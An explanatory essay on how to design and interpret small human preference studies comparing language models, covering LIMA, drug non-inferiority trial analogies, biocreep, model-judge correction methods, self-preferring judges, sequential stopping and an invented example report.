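Zhou and colleagues used preference figures to argue for their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. It holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to continue text, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for that later training. They concluded from LIMA's results that "only limited instruction tuning data is necessary" for high-quality output.

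The comparison with GPT-4 provides little evidence about whether the method works. GPT-4 was clearly ahead, and its advantage could have come from its pretraining, its fine-tuning or both. The result supports the claim that people sometimes like LIMA's answer at least as much as GPT-4's, but it can't show whether LIMA would have done better with 50,000 good examples instead of 1,000.

The comparison with Alpaca 65B is more informative because both models started as LLaMA 65B, so pretraining can't explain a difference between them. LIMA won about twice as often as it lost. So on these prompts, LIMA's 1,000 examples produced a better-liked model than Alpaca's 52,000.

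But the two sets also differed in who wrote the answers and how long they were. People wrote most of LIMA's answers, while text-davinci-003 generated Alpaca's. LIMA's training answers were long, averaging nearly 700 tokens. When Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 of Alpaca's examples, the model's answers averaged only 278 characters. Annotators who like long answers would have favoured LIMA for that reason alone.

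The test prompts may have helped LIMA too. One group of authors wrote training examples and another wrote most of the test prompts, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge "significant contact between the groups". Of 50 test prompts they examined, 43 had a training example with a somewhat similar format. The human study also didn't include LLaMA 65B without fine-tuning, so its results don't show how much the 1,000 examples added.

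Their best evidence about quantity came from a smaller experiment. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on increasingly large samples from one source of good answers, the question forum Stack Exchange, and had ChatGPT grade the results. The grades did not improve even when the sample grew 16-fold. This experiment changed only the number of examples, so it tests the claim more directly than any of the five human comparisons, although a model supplied the grades.

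In other comparisons with a shared starting model, more examples also didn't always help. In Dubois and colleagues' table, training on 52,000 examples did no better than training on 10,000. *AlpaGasus* (2023) compared a 13-billion-parameter Alpaca with a version trained on a selected part of the same data. Three people judged responses to 160 prompts, and by majority vote the version with fewer examples had 63 wins, 64 ties and 33 losses. Excluding ties, it won 65.6 percent of the time, with an interval of about 56 to 74 percent. Although the study was of ordinary size, it could support a claim about the training data because the starting model was the same and the difference was large.

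### Later tests of the claim

Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, compared LIMA's 1,000 examples with the 1,000 longest from Alpaca. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each set under 16 combinations of training settings, such as the number of passes through the data, and had GPT-4o judge the answers. Alpaca's examples did better under some settings and LIMA's under others. With the settings that produced the best models, Alpaca's were arguably better. Much of LIMA's advantage over the full Alpaca set may therefore have come from the length of its examples, though a model judge may also favor long answers more than people do.

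Training settings mattered a great deal even when the starting model and data stayed the same. When two models trained on LIMA's examples with different settings were compared on 180 prompts, one won 142 comparisons and lost 31, with 7 ties, for a win rate of 82 percent excluding ties. A fair comparison of methods therefore requires tuning each one with similar care, as well as using the same starting model. Otherwise, researchers may only be measuring which method happened to suit their settings.

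In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested whether preference was a good measure. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and separately on 1,000 mathematics examples. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, the LIMA version answered 14.7 percent correctly and the mathematics version 46.5 percent. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA version's 84.4 percent of the time and the mathematics version's 0.24 percent. People might have checked the arithmetic more carefully, but GPT-4o favored the less accurate model so heavily that its preferences are poor evidence of mathematical ability.

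Raghavendra and colleagues also found that the models' formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while their reasoning errors kept falling as the researchers added thousands more. This fits what Gudibande and colleagues found with models that imitated ChatGPT. Crowd workers' ratings of those models soon stopped rising with more imitation data, but rose when the starting model was larger.

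Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, defend a revised form of the hypothesis. They measure how much information a model needs to reach a given score on a task by the length of the shortest program that gets it there, including any prompt, training data or extra weights it contains. Nobody can calculate the true minimum, so they searched for short programs that work. Without adaptation, their three pretrained models solved 2.6 to 29.6 percent of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2 percent.

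This is strong evidence that the model had already learned most of what it needed during pretraining. It doesn't show that 1,000 examples are enough, because the measure counts only the finished program, not the data used to find it. Further training also raised the best score for another model, SmolLM3, from 58.4 to 82.8 percent, though that training included GSM8K's own practice problems.

The dispute is partly about what "enough" means. Raghavendra and colleagues took the hypothesis to mean that a few examples should bring a model close to its best performance, and showed that they don't. Vergara-Browne and colleagues require only strong performance and don't specify how strong. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) used a narrower definition, counting as superficial only what a model can gain from changes to its final layer, and found that mathematical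 reasoning needs more than that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that changing the final layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model and that the restriction is unjustified.

A modest version of LIMA's conclusion has held up well, namely that a small set of good examples can teach a capable pretrained model to answer in a way that people like. The evidence is against extending that conclusion to accuracy on harder tasks, which LIMA's preference figures did not measure.

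### When near-parity is good evidence

If the starting model loses badly to the baseline, reaching 50 percent implies a large improvement. Suppose a model wins 15 of 100 decisive judgements before training and 50 of 100 after, against the same baseline answers. The baseline's size and secret training data can't explain the improvement, because they are the same in both comparisons.

The Wilson interval is 9.3 to 23.3 percent for the untrained model and 40.4 to 59.6 percent for the trained one. The gain is 35 points. Its standard error combines those of the two win rates, which are 3.6 and 5 points:

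√(3.6² + 5²) = 6.1 points

The 95 percent interval for the gain is therefore about 23 to 47 points. A study with 100 judgements is too small to show that the trained model is within 5 points of the baseline, but it can easily show that the model improved. Even a final score of 40 percent would have been enough to show an improvement.

The calculation assumes that the judgements are independent and that the two comparisons used the same prompts, asked the same kind of annotator the same question, and treated ties the same way. Both versions also need the same length limit and a fair chance to answer. A model trained only to continue text may do much better if its prompt includes a few sample answers, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues' 545-byte program suggests. Testing it without them exaggerates how much the later training added.

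A large gain over an untrained model shows that the training as a whole had an effect, but almost any sensible fine-tuning would have one. Fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on ten thousand ordinary examples raised its win rate from 6.5 to 44.3 percent. Suppose a team invents a new method, wins 50 comparisons in 100, and finds that plain fine-tuning of the same model wins 44. The difference is 6 points, with an interval from about −8 to +20. The score of 50 is then strong evidence that the new method beats no training, but very weak evidence that it beats plain fine-tuning, which is what most papers on training methods need to show.

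### Drug trials against an existing treatment

Medical researchers have long faced a similar problem. When an effective drug for a serious disease already exists, it is usually unethical to give some patients a placebo, so researchers compare the new drug with the old one. If the new drug is about as good, they still have to argue that it is better than a placebo.

FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the US edition of the international guideline ICH E10, explains when that argument works. Two drugs will look alike if both worked in the trial or if neither did, so the trial must have had assay sensitivity, the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective one. A trial demonstrates this ability only when it finds a difference. In depression, for example, effective drugs often fail to beat a placebo even in well-run trials,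 so a tie between two such drugs proves little. A near-even preference study has the same weakness unless it includes a positive control.

The old drug's effect must also hold under the conditions of the new trial, which FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) calls the constancy assumption. When researchers established that ACE inhibitors reduce deaths from heart failure, several other drugs were not yet standard treatment, so nobody can be sure that the benefit is as large in patients who take those drugs too. The equivalent mistake in a preference study is to borrow the untrained model's score from an earlier paper. Untrained LLaMA 7B won 6.5 percent of comparisons when Dubois and colleagues' crowd workers judged it and 11.3 percent when their simulated annotators did, and different prompts could also change the figure.

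To set the margin under the FDA guidance, the agency first estimates how much better the old drug is than a placebo, using the cautious end of the 95 percent interval. Earlier trials suggested that streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, cut deaths after a heart attack by 2.6 percentage points, with a cautious estimate of 2.1. The FDA wanted any new drug of this type to keep at least half of the 2.1 points. A trial of one such drug, reteplase, therefore had to rule out an increase in deaths of 1.05 points compared with streptokinase, and it did.

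The same steps work for the model that went from 15 to 50 percent. The cautious estimate of the untrained model's win rate is the top of its interval, 23.3 percent, which is 26.7 points below even. The trained model's interval must lie above 23.3 percent to show that training had any effect, and above about 36.7 percent to show that it closed at least half of the gap. The interval starts at 40.4 percent, so the model passes both tests. Using the unfavourable end of both intervals supports a gain of at least 17 points instead of 23, which leaves some room for small differences in conditions.

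Passing such a test shows that the new treatment works, but the FDA warns that it rarely shows that the two treatments are equivalent. The margin can therefore be much wider than the 5 or 10 points needed to claim equality.

An important part of the drug-trial analogy fails when the baseline is another company's model. Drug researchers assign patients to the two treatments at random, so the groups are alike apart from the drug. A proprietary baseline differs from the tested model in its starting model as well as its training. Comparing the two is like giving the new drug to one group and the old drug to a younger, healthier group. Equal results would not show that the drugs were equally good. In a preference study, only the comparison between trained and untrained versions of one model resembles a randomised trial.

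Preference studies also have an advantage over drug trials, because testing the starting model harms nobody. *Through the looking glass*, an introduction to non-inferiority trials, reports that the European Medicines Agency recommends adding a placebo group wherever possible. The equivalent in a preference study is to test the starting model too, which takes about 100 more judgements, so researchers who have its weights rarely have a good reason to rely on an old score.

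### How near-ties add up

Suppose a team shows that its model roughly ties with a well-known one. A second team then uses the first team's model as its baseline and reports another tie, and so on. If each new model is slightly worse than the last, the losses accumulate even though no single study detects them.

If rating differences add across steps, as the Elo formula assumes, then the odds of winning multiply. A true win rate of 45 percent at each step corresponds to odds of 0.45/0.55, or 0.818. After four steps, the odds are 0.818⁴ = 0.448, which is a win rate of 0.448/1.448, or 31 percent.

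| Model | True win rate against the previous model | Predicted win rate against the first model |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 45% | 45% |
| Third | 45% | 40% |
| Fourth | 45% | 35% |
| Fifth | 45% | 31% |

A study of 100 items can produce a tie even when the true win rate is 45 percent. If four such studies each compared a new model with the previous one, and each new model had a true win rate of 45 percent, more than half the time none of the four would find a significant difference. Yet people would prefer the first model to the last by more than two to one.

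Drug researchers call this biocreep. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates it with four successive drugs that are 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent less effective than the original treatment. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, estimated the risk by simulating 174 real trials with their margins and sample sizes. They assumed that 69 percent of the new treatments entering such trials were at least slightly worse than the old ones. Under that assumption, a treatment that passed the median trial still had a 56 percent chance of being worse. The exact figure depends on the assumption, but it shows that a wide margin gives little protection.

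Losses accumulate only if the errors tend in one direction. If each new model were as likely to have a true win rate of 55 percent as 45, the gains and losses would tend to cancel out. Publication makes a downward bias more likely, because a team whose model is slightly worse than a famous baseline has a result worth announcing if luck raises its score to 50, but may not publish a score of 42. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on the original drug's trials against placebo. For models, the simplest equivalent is to compare each new model with the first baseline as well as the latest one.

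### When preferences are not transitive

The 31 percent prediction assumes that one rating per model is enough to predict every comparison. Preferences are transitive if someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Each person's preferences can be transitive even if the group's win rates are not.

Suppose half of the annotators rank three models B, A, C from best to worst, and the other half rank them A, C, B. A ties with B, and B ties with C, because the annotators split evenly on each pair. Yet every annotator prefers A to C. Two models can therefore both tie with B, even with no measurement error, when one of them beats the other 100 percent of the time. The same thing can happen across prompts if B is best at one kind of request and worst at another.

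Win rates can also form a cycle. If a third of annotators rank the models A > B > C, a third B > C > A, and a third C > A > B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Elo formula would predict from the first two rates that A beats C 80 percent of the time, but A wins only 33 percent of the time.

This matters for the model that improved from 15 to 50 percent. The Elo formula predicts that people would prefer the trained version to the untrained one 85 percent of the time. Without that formula, and assuming each annotator ranks the answers consistently, the two scores guarantee only that people would prefer it at least 35 percent of the time. That is the minimum share of cases (50 − 15) in which the trained answer beats the baseline and the untrained one loses to it. The real figure is probably far higher, and a direct comparison of the two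 versions would measure it without any assumption about ratings.

*Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) shows that ratings can also get the order wrong when a true order exists. In its simulation of three models, A beat B 75 percent of the time and B beat C 51 percent of the time. When each result changed the ratings very slightly, C finished above B. With the larger adjustment that is standard for experienced chess players, B correctly finished ahead. The error probably came from slow updating rather than circular preferences. Limited data can also reverse the order. In a sample of 1,000 comparisons, a model with a true win rate of 51 percent will come out behind about a quarter of the time.

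### Choosing the comparison after seeing the result

A near-even score is also weaker evidence if the researchers could choose which comparison to report. Suppose a model's true win rate is 45 percent against each of four baselines. In a study of 100 judgements, it has about an 18 percent chance of winning at least half. If the researchers run four independent studies, one per baseline, and report only the best result, the chance rises to 1 − 0.82⁴, or about 55 percent. Testing four sets of prompts against one baseline and reporting the best result has the same effect.

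Baselines usually differ in strength, so the choice of which to report can affect the result even more. LIMA lost heavily to GPT-4, came fairly close to Bard and beat text-davinci-003. A paper that included only Bard would have shown a near-even result against a major company's chatbot. Zhou and colleagues published all five comparisons, so readers can see where LIMA stood. Researchers can also influence the result by choosing how to count ties after seeing the votes.

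The choice of prompts can favour a model without any dishonesty. E10 describes a trial whose patients had already failed to respond to the old drug, which biases the result towards the new one. Researchers introduce a similar bias if they collect prompts because a well-known model answered them badly. A win on those prompts is real, but it doesn't carry over to ordinary requests. E10 also warns against testing a rival drug at too low a dose, which is like running the baseline with little reasoning effort or a short length limit.

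Selecting which results to report can exaggerate a method's effect as well as a model's standing. The FDA guidance warns against leaving out earlier trials in which the old drug showed no benefit, because omitting them makes the drug's effect look larger than it is. A team makes the same error if it tests its untrained model with several prompts and reports only the worst score, or if it tries 16 training settings for its own method and only one for the rival. Moon and colleagues recommend reporting each dataset at the best settings found for it. This is fair only if the researchers search equally hard for each dataset and choose the settings using prompts that are not in the test. Zhou and colleagues, for example, used 50 extra prompts to decide which saved version of LIMA to test.

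## How can about 100 human judgements be made to say more?

Researchers learn the most from 100 human judgements when each judgement covers a different item and the work is spread over many annotators. A language model can serve as an extra judge, but it rarely adds as much as doubling the number of human judgements would. Choosing prompts on which the compared models differ more can make a gap easier to detect, though the result then applies to a narrower set of requests.

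### Choosing prompts that separate the models

Prompts that both models answer equally well add almost nothing to a comparison. Suppose 40 percent of prompts are like this, so annotators choose at random, and the tested model wins 60 percent of comparisons on the rest. Its overall win rate is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 60 = 56 percent, and by Lee's formula researchers need about 730 judgements to reliably distinguish that from 50 percent. If they leave out the uninformative prompts, the win rate rises to 60 percent and 263 judgements are enough.

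However, the 60 percent win rate applies only to the remaining prompts. People who send the full mix of requests would still prefer the tested model only 56 percent of the time. Researchers need to select the prompts before the study, for example by checking which ones revealed differences between earlier models. If they drop prompts after seeing the votes, they can produce almost any score.

Lee argues that curated prompts make models easier to tell apart in practice. He compared Chatbot Arena, where users write their own prompts, with MT-Bench, a fixed set of questions with human votes on answers from six models. For pairs of models that appeared in both, he measured how much the win rate varied from prompt to prompt. The median variance was 0.102 in the Arena and 0.066 on MT-Bench, about 35% lower.

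The comparison is less informative than it looks because almost every Arena prompt had only one vote for a given pair, so its win rate was either 0 or 100 percent. The variance of such win rates depends only on the overall win rate. When one model wins about 88.5 percent of the time, the variance is 0.102, even if the choice of prompt makes no difference. MT-Bench questions had several votes each, so Lee could separate out the noise from individual votes, which was 0.015. Adding that noise back reduces the ratio from 1.5 to roughly 1.3.

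Lee's tables also don't show wider gaps on MT-Bench than in the Arena. The median preference gap was 28.5 points on MT-Bench and 32.1 in the Arena, and 3 of 15 pairs were within 10 points on MT-Bench, compared with 6 of 34 in the Arena. The two sets contain different pairs of models, so these figures don't show whether curation helps.

### Moving judgements to the most informative prompts

Researchers could also learn during the study which types of prompt separate the models, and concentrate on those. Lee tested a two-stage method that collects a few judgements on every type, then collects the rest only on the types with the widest gaps between the models. He proved that if the differences are spread across many types, no such method does much better in the worst case than sampling each type in proportion to its share of prompts. The two-stage method helps only when a few types account for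 most of the difference.

He then replayed existing votes to see which situation was more common. In the Arena, where he grouped prompts into broad types such as languages, the method gave no benefit on average. On MT-Bench, it raised the average power across 15 pairs from 6.7 to 8.1 percent, but most pairs showed no gain.

A study with 100 judgements is almost too small for this. Lee recommends screening each type with at least 10 log(K) judgements, where K is the number of types. With five types and the natural logarithm, that is at least 17 judgements per type, or 85 in total, which leaves at most 15 for the comparison.

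How judgements are allocated matters more for leaderboards than for a study of two models, because leaderboard researchers must also decide which models to compare. *UNICBE* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) saved over 17 percent of judgements, compared with random selection, by spreading comparisons more evenly over models and prompts.

Fixing the mix of prompts in advance is simpler and needs no extra judgements. If half of users' requests are emails and half are code, researchers can sample exactly 50 of each instead of leaving the split to chance, and the result still describes the full mix. If the tested model wins 70 percent of comparisons on emails and 30 percent on code, fixing the split reduces the standard error from 5 points to √(0.21/100) = 4.6 points.

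### More items or more votes per item?

With n items and m votes on each, the variance of the win rate has two components:

variance = B/n + W/(n × m)

B is the variance between items in the chance of winning a vote, and W is the variance between votes on the same item. Collecting more votes per item reduces only the contribution from W, while adding items reduces both contributions.

Suppose a team can pay for 300 judgements, the true win rate is 50 percent, and two votes on the same item have a correlation of 0.4. The total variance of one vote is 0.25, so B is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 and W is 0.15.

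| Items × votes | Variance between items (B/n) | Variance between votes (W/300) | 95% interval | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 1 | 0.00033 | 0.0005 | ± 5.7 points | 300 |
| 150 × 2 | 0.00067 | 0.0005 | ± 6.7 points | 214 |
| 100 × 3 | 0.00100 | 0.0005 | ± 7.6 points | 167 |
| 60 × 5 | 0.00167 | 0.0005 | ± 9.1 points | 115 |
| 30 × 10 | 0.00333 | 0.0005 | ± 12.1 points | 65 |

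One vote per item is best when new items take no work to prepare. If preparing an item takes as much work as collecting c votes, the best number of votes per item is √(c × W/B). With the values above and c = 6, that is √(6 × 1.5) = 3. Three votes per item can make sense when experts have to write each task, but not when researchers can draw prompts from a large existing collection.

Published work mostly supports using more items rather than more ratings per item. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used crowd workers to check descriptions of what individual neurons in a network respond to, and compared the expected error for different budgets. One or two raters per input worked best for most budgets, depending on how the researchers combined the ratings. With about $0.70 to spend on each description, they chose 90 inputs with two raters each. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026)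 cites a similar result by Dorner and Hardt, who showed that, under some assumptions about yes-or-no comparisons, a large budget can be better spent on new items than on repeated labels.

In contrast, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulations that studies with a fixed budget were sometimes more reproducible with fewer items and as many as 100 responses on each. The simulations covered several performance measures, and a measure that depends on the distribution of answers to an item needs many answers per item. A win rate is an average of votes, so the formula above applies, and extra items help at least as much as extra votes per item.

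Spreading the votes over more people also helps. If votes by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, 300 items with one vote each have an effective sample size of 76 with five annotators and 207 with 30. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found a similar effect in ratings of toxic text. The best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 when the analysis accounted for each rater's behaviour across items.

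A few repeated votes can still help show whether a near-even score hides large differences between prompts. A team with 300 judgements could collect three votes on each of 30 items and one on each of 210 others. If the team averaged the votes within each item first, the interval would be plus or minus 6.2 points, slightly wider than the 5.7 for 300 separate items.

### Correcting a model judge with human judgements

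A language model can judge thousands of items cheaply, but its judgements differ systematically from people's. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, uses a small sample of human judgements to estimate and correct the model's average error.

Suppose researchers have 1,100 items. They choose 100 at random for people to judge and have a language model judge all 1,100. On the 100 items, people pick the tested model 52 percent of the time and the model judge picks it 60 percent, so the judge overstates the win rate by 8 points. On the other 1,000 items, the judge picks the tested model 58 percent of the time. Subtracting the error gives a corrected win rate of 58 − 8 = 50 percent.

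Without the correction, the judge's 58 percent would have a 95 percent interval of about 55 to 61 percent, and the tested model would seem to have won. Judging more items would narrow the interval around the wrong number. Arawjo (2026) therefore warns in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* against ever running significance tests on raw judge scores. In simulations, such tests could give false positives about 37 percent of the time even when the judge's yes-or-no verdicts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 with people's, which is usually described as almost perfect agreement.

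A biased judge can also create a false tie. Arawjo constructs an example in which a developer tests whether plainer writing improves an interview-practice tool. The plainer version is 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale, but the judge favours long answers and scores the two versions almost equally, with a difference of −0.08. Correcting the scores with 15 human ratings per version gives an estimated difference of 1.43 points, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32.

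Subtracting the full error can add as much noise as it removes, because researchers estimate that error from only 100 items. A refinement called PPI++ gives the model judge a weight λ between 0 and 1:

win rate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the other items − judge's rate on the shared items)

A weight of 0 leaves out the model judge's verdicts, and a weight of 1 applies the full correction. The best weight depends mainly on r, the correlation between human and model verdicts on the same items. If r is 0.5, the best weight here is about 0.45, and the estimate is 52 + 0.45 × (58 − 60) = 51.1 percent. With a weight of 1, the estimate would be slightly less precise than one based on the human judgements alone.

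### How much can a model judge add?

With the best weight and unlimited model judgements, the effective sample size grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²). Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that no unbiased method can do better with yes-or-no verdicts unless it also uses information about the prompts. The table applies this formula to 100 human judgements.

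| Correlation r | Effective sample size, unlimited model judgements | Effective sample size, 1,000 extra model judgements | 95% interval with 1,000 extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model judge | 100 | 100 | ± 9.8 points |
| 0.18 | 103 | 103 | ± 9.7 points |
| 0.5 | 133 | 129 | ± 8.6 points |
| 0.7 | 196 | 180 | ± 7.3 points |

If people and the model judge each split their verdicts evenly between the two models, a correlation of 0.5 means they agree on 75 percent of items, and 0.7 means 85 percent. Real judges often agree with people less than this. GPT-4's 69.2 percent agreement with the human majority in the *AlpacaEval* data corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38 and a gain of 17 percent. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) reports a correlation of only 0.18 between GPT-5.2's verdicts and human votes on Arena data. Xu and Sun propose using the judge's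 verdicts only on the kinds of items where they are informative.

Disagreement between people also limits the gain. If two people's votes on the same item have a correlation of 0.4, even a judge that predicted exactly what share of people would prefer each answer would have a correlation of at most √0.4 = 0.63 with a single person's vote. That would raise the effective sample size by a factor of at most 1/(1 − 0.4) = 1.67, from 100 to 167. Showing equivalence within 5 points would still take about 510 human judgements, down from 856. A judge can reach a correlation of 0.7 with a single person's vote only if two people agree on at least about 75 percent of items.

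Dorner and colleagues are best known for showing another limit, that a model judge can't more than double the effective sample size if it agrees with the correct scores no more often than the tested model succeeds. This limit matters when a judge marks answers from a model better than itself. It matters little in a near-even preference study, because at a 50 percent win rate the condition holds only if the judge agrees with people no more than half the time, which is no better than guessing. In their MT-Bench data, though, the possible gain in effective sample size from using GPT-4 as a judge stayed below a factor of two for all six models.

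Arawjo suggests aiming for an r² of at least 0.4, which multiplies the effective sample size by about 1.5, and not using a judge whose r² is below 0.2. By the calculation above, 0.4 is the most that any judge could reach if people agree on only 70 percent of items. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human judgements on randomly chosen items. Researchers who adjust the judge's instructions should use separate items to do it, because otherwise the judge will look more accurate on the human sample than it is elsewhere.

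*Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to 12 models from Chatbot Arena. Rankings based only on verdicts from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Claude 3 were often inconsistent with human preferences. Adding a small set of human votes made each model's estimated range of ranks more likely to include its true rank.

### Judges that favour their own answers

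A judge is especially likely to be biased if it also wrote some of the answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who wrote them. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer.

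All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average, even with names hidden. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the researchers revealed the names on 200 questions, the average fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. The models may be responding to familiar style or formatting. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so the results show how the judges differ but not which is closest to expert opinion.

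Researchers should therefore avoid using the tested model or the baseline as the judge, and preferably avoid other models from the same companies. Prediction-powered inference corrects the average effect of self-preference even when its cause is unknown. But the correction is valid only for the judge and pair of models that the human sample covers. A team that changes the baseline needs new human judgements, because the judge may favour the new baseline to a different degree.

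### Stopping early

If researchers check the votes as they arrive and stop once the result looks clear, an ordinary test is more likely to give a false positive, because each check is another chance to get a significant result by luck. If two models are equal and researchers test for a difference at five equally spaced points, the chance of at least one significant result is about 14 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single test.

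Stopping early can also produce a false tie. A model with a true win rate of 45 percent has a 41 percent chance of winning at least half of the first 20 judgements, compared with 18 percent for the full 100. Researchers who stop as soon as the score looks even will report many more ties than they should.

A sequential test allows repeated checks by using a stricter threshold. One version is based on a rule that O'Brien and Fleming published for clinical trials in 1979. In a study of 100 decisive judgements, the researchers check after every 20 and stop only if one model has at least 22 more wins than the other. That means a score of at least 31 to 9 after 40 judgements, 41 to 19 after 60, or 61 to 39 after 100. Two equal models would reach such a lead in about 4 percent of studies.

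If people prefer one model 70 percent of the time, this stopping rule ends the study by the 60th judgement about two thirds of the time. It avoids almost no judgements when the models are close, because neither is likely to build a large lead. A team that hopes to show equality should plan to collect the full sample. An equivalence test also needs its own correction if the team intends to check it more than once.

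### A model report

The following report describes an invented study with 100 main items and 30 control items.

> We compared our model with Baseline X, version of October 1, 2026, on 100 prompts drawn at random from 5,000 user requests. None of the prompts appeared in our fine-tuning data. We collected the baseline's answers from its maker's service on November 3–5, with no system prompt, default sampling settings, medium reasoning effort and no web search. Both models had a limit of 2,000 tokens. Before collecting votes, we decided to count a tie as half a win and to call the models equivalent if the true win rate was within 10 points of 50 percent. We did not look at the results until annotators had judged every item. We recruited 65 annotators, who judged two items each. They saw the answers without model names and in random order, and chose the one they would rather receive or declared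 a tie. Our model had 40 wins, 22 ties and 38 losses. In five of the ties, the annotator marked both answers as bad. The win rate was 51.0 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 42.3 to 59.7 and a 90 percent interval of 43.7 to 58.3. Both intervals fall within our 10-point margin, but neither would fall within a 5-point one. Without ties, the win rate was 51.3 percent and the 90 percent interval was 42.0 to 60.6, which narrowly misses the 10-point margin. As a positive control, we paired the baseline with an older, weaker model on 30 other items. Annotators preferred the baseline on 22 and the weaker model on 6, and declared 2 ties. We did not test our starting model, so we cannot say how much our training method contributed. We have released the prompts, all the answers and every vote, with an anonymous number for each annotator.

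This result depended partly on luck, because two equal models with the same share of ties would pass the 10-point test in only about 46 percent of studies of this size.

If the team had used a model judge as well, its report would also need to give the judge's exact version and instructions, how the team chose the items for people to judge, the correlation between human and model verdicts, and the effective sample size. All of these are on Arawjo's checklist for such studies.

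A single sentence in an abstract can state the baseline's version, how ties were counted and the equivalence margin: "In 100 blind comparisons, our model scored 51 percent against Baseline X (October 2026), counting ties as half wins, which is equivalent within 10 points."
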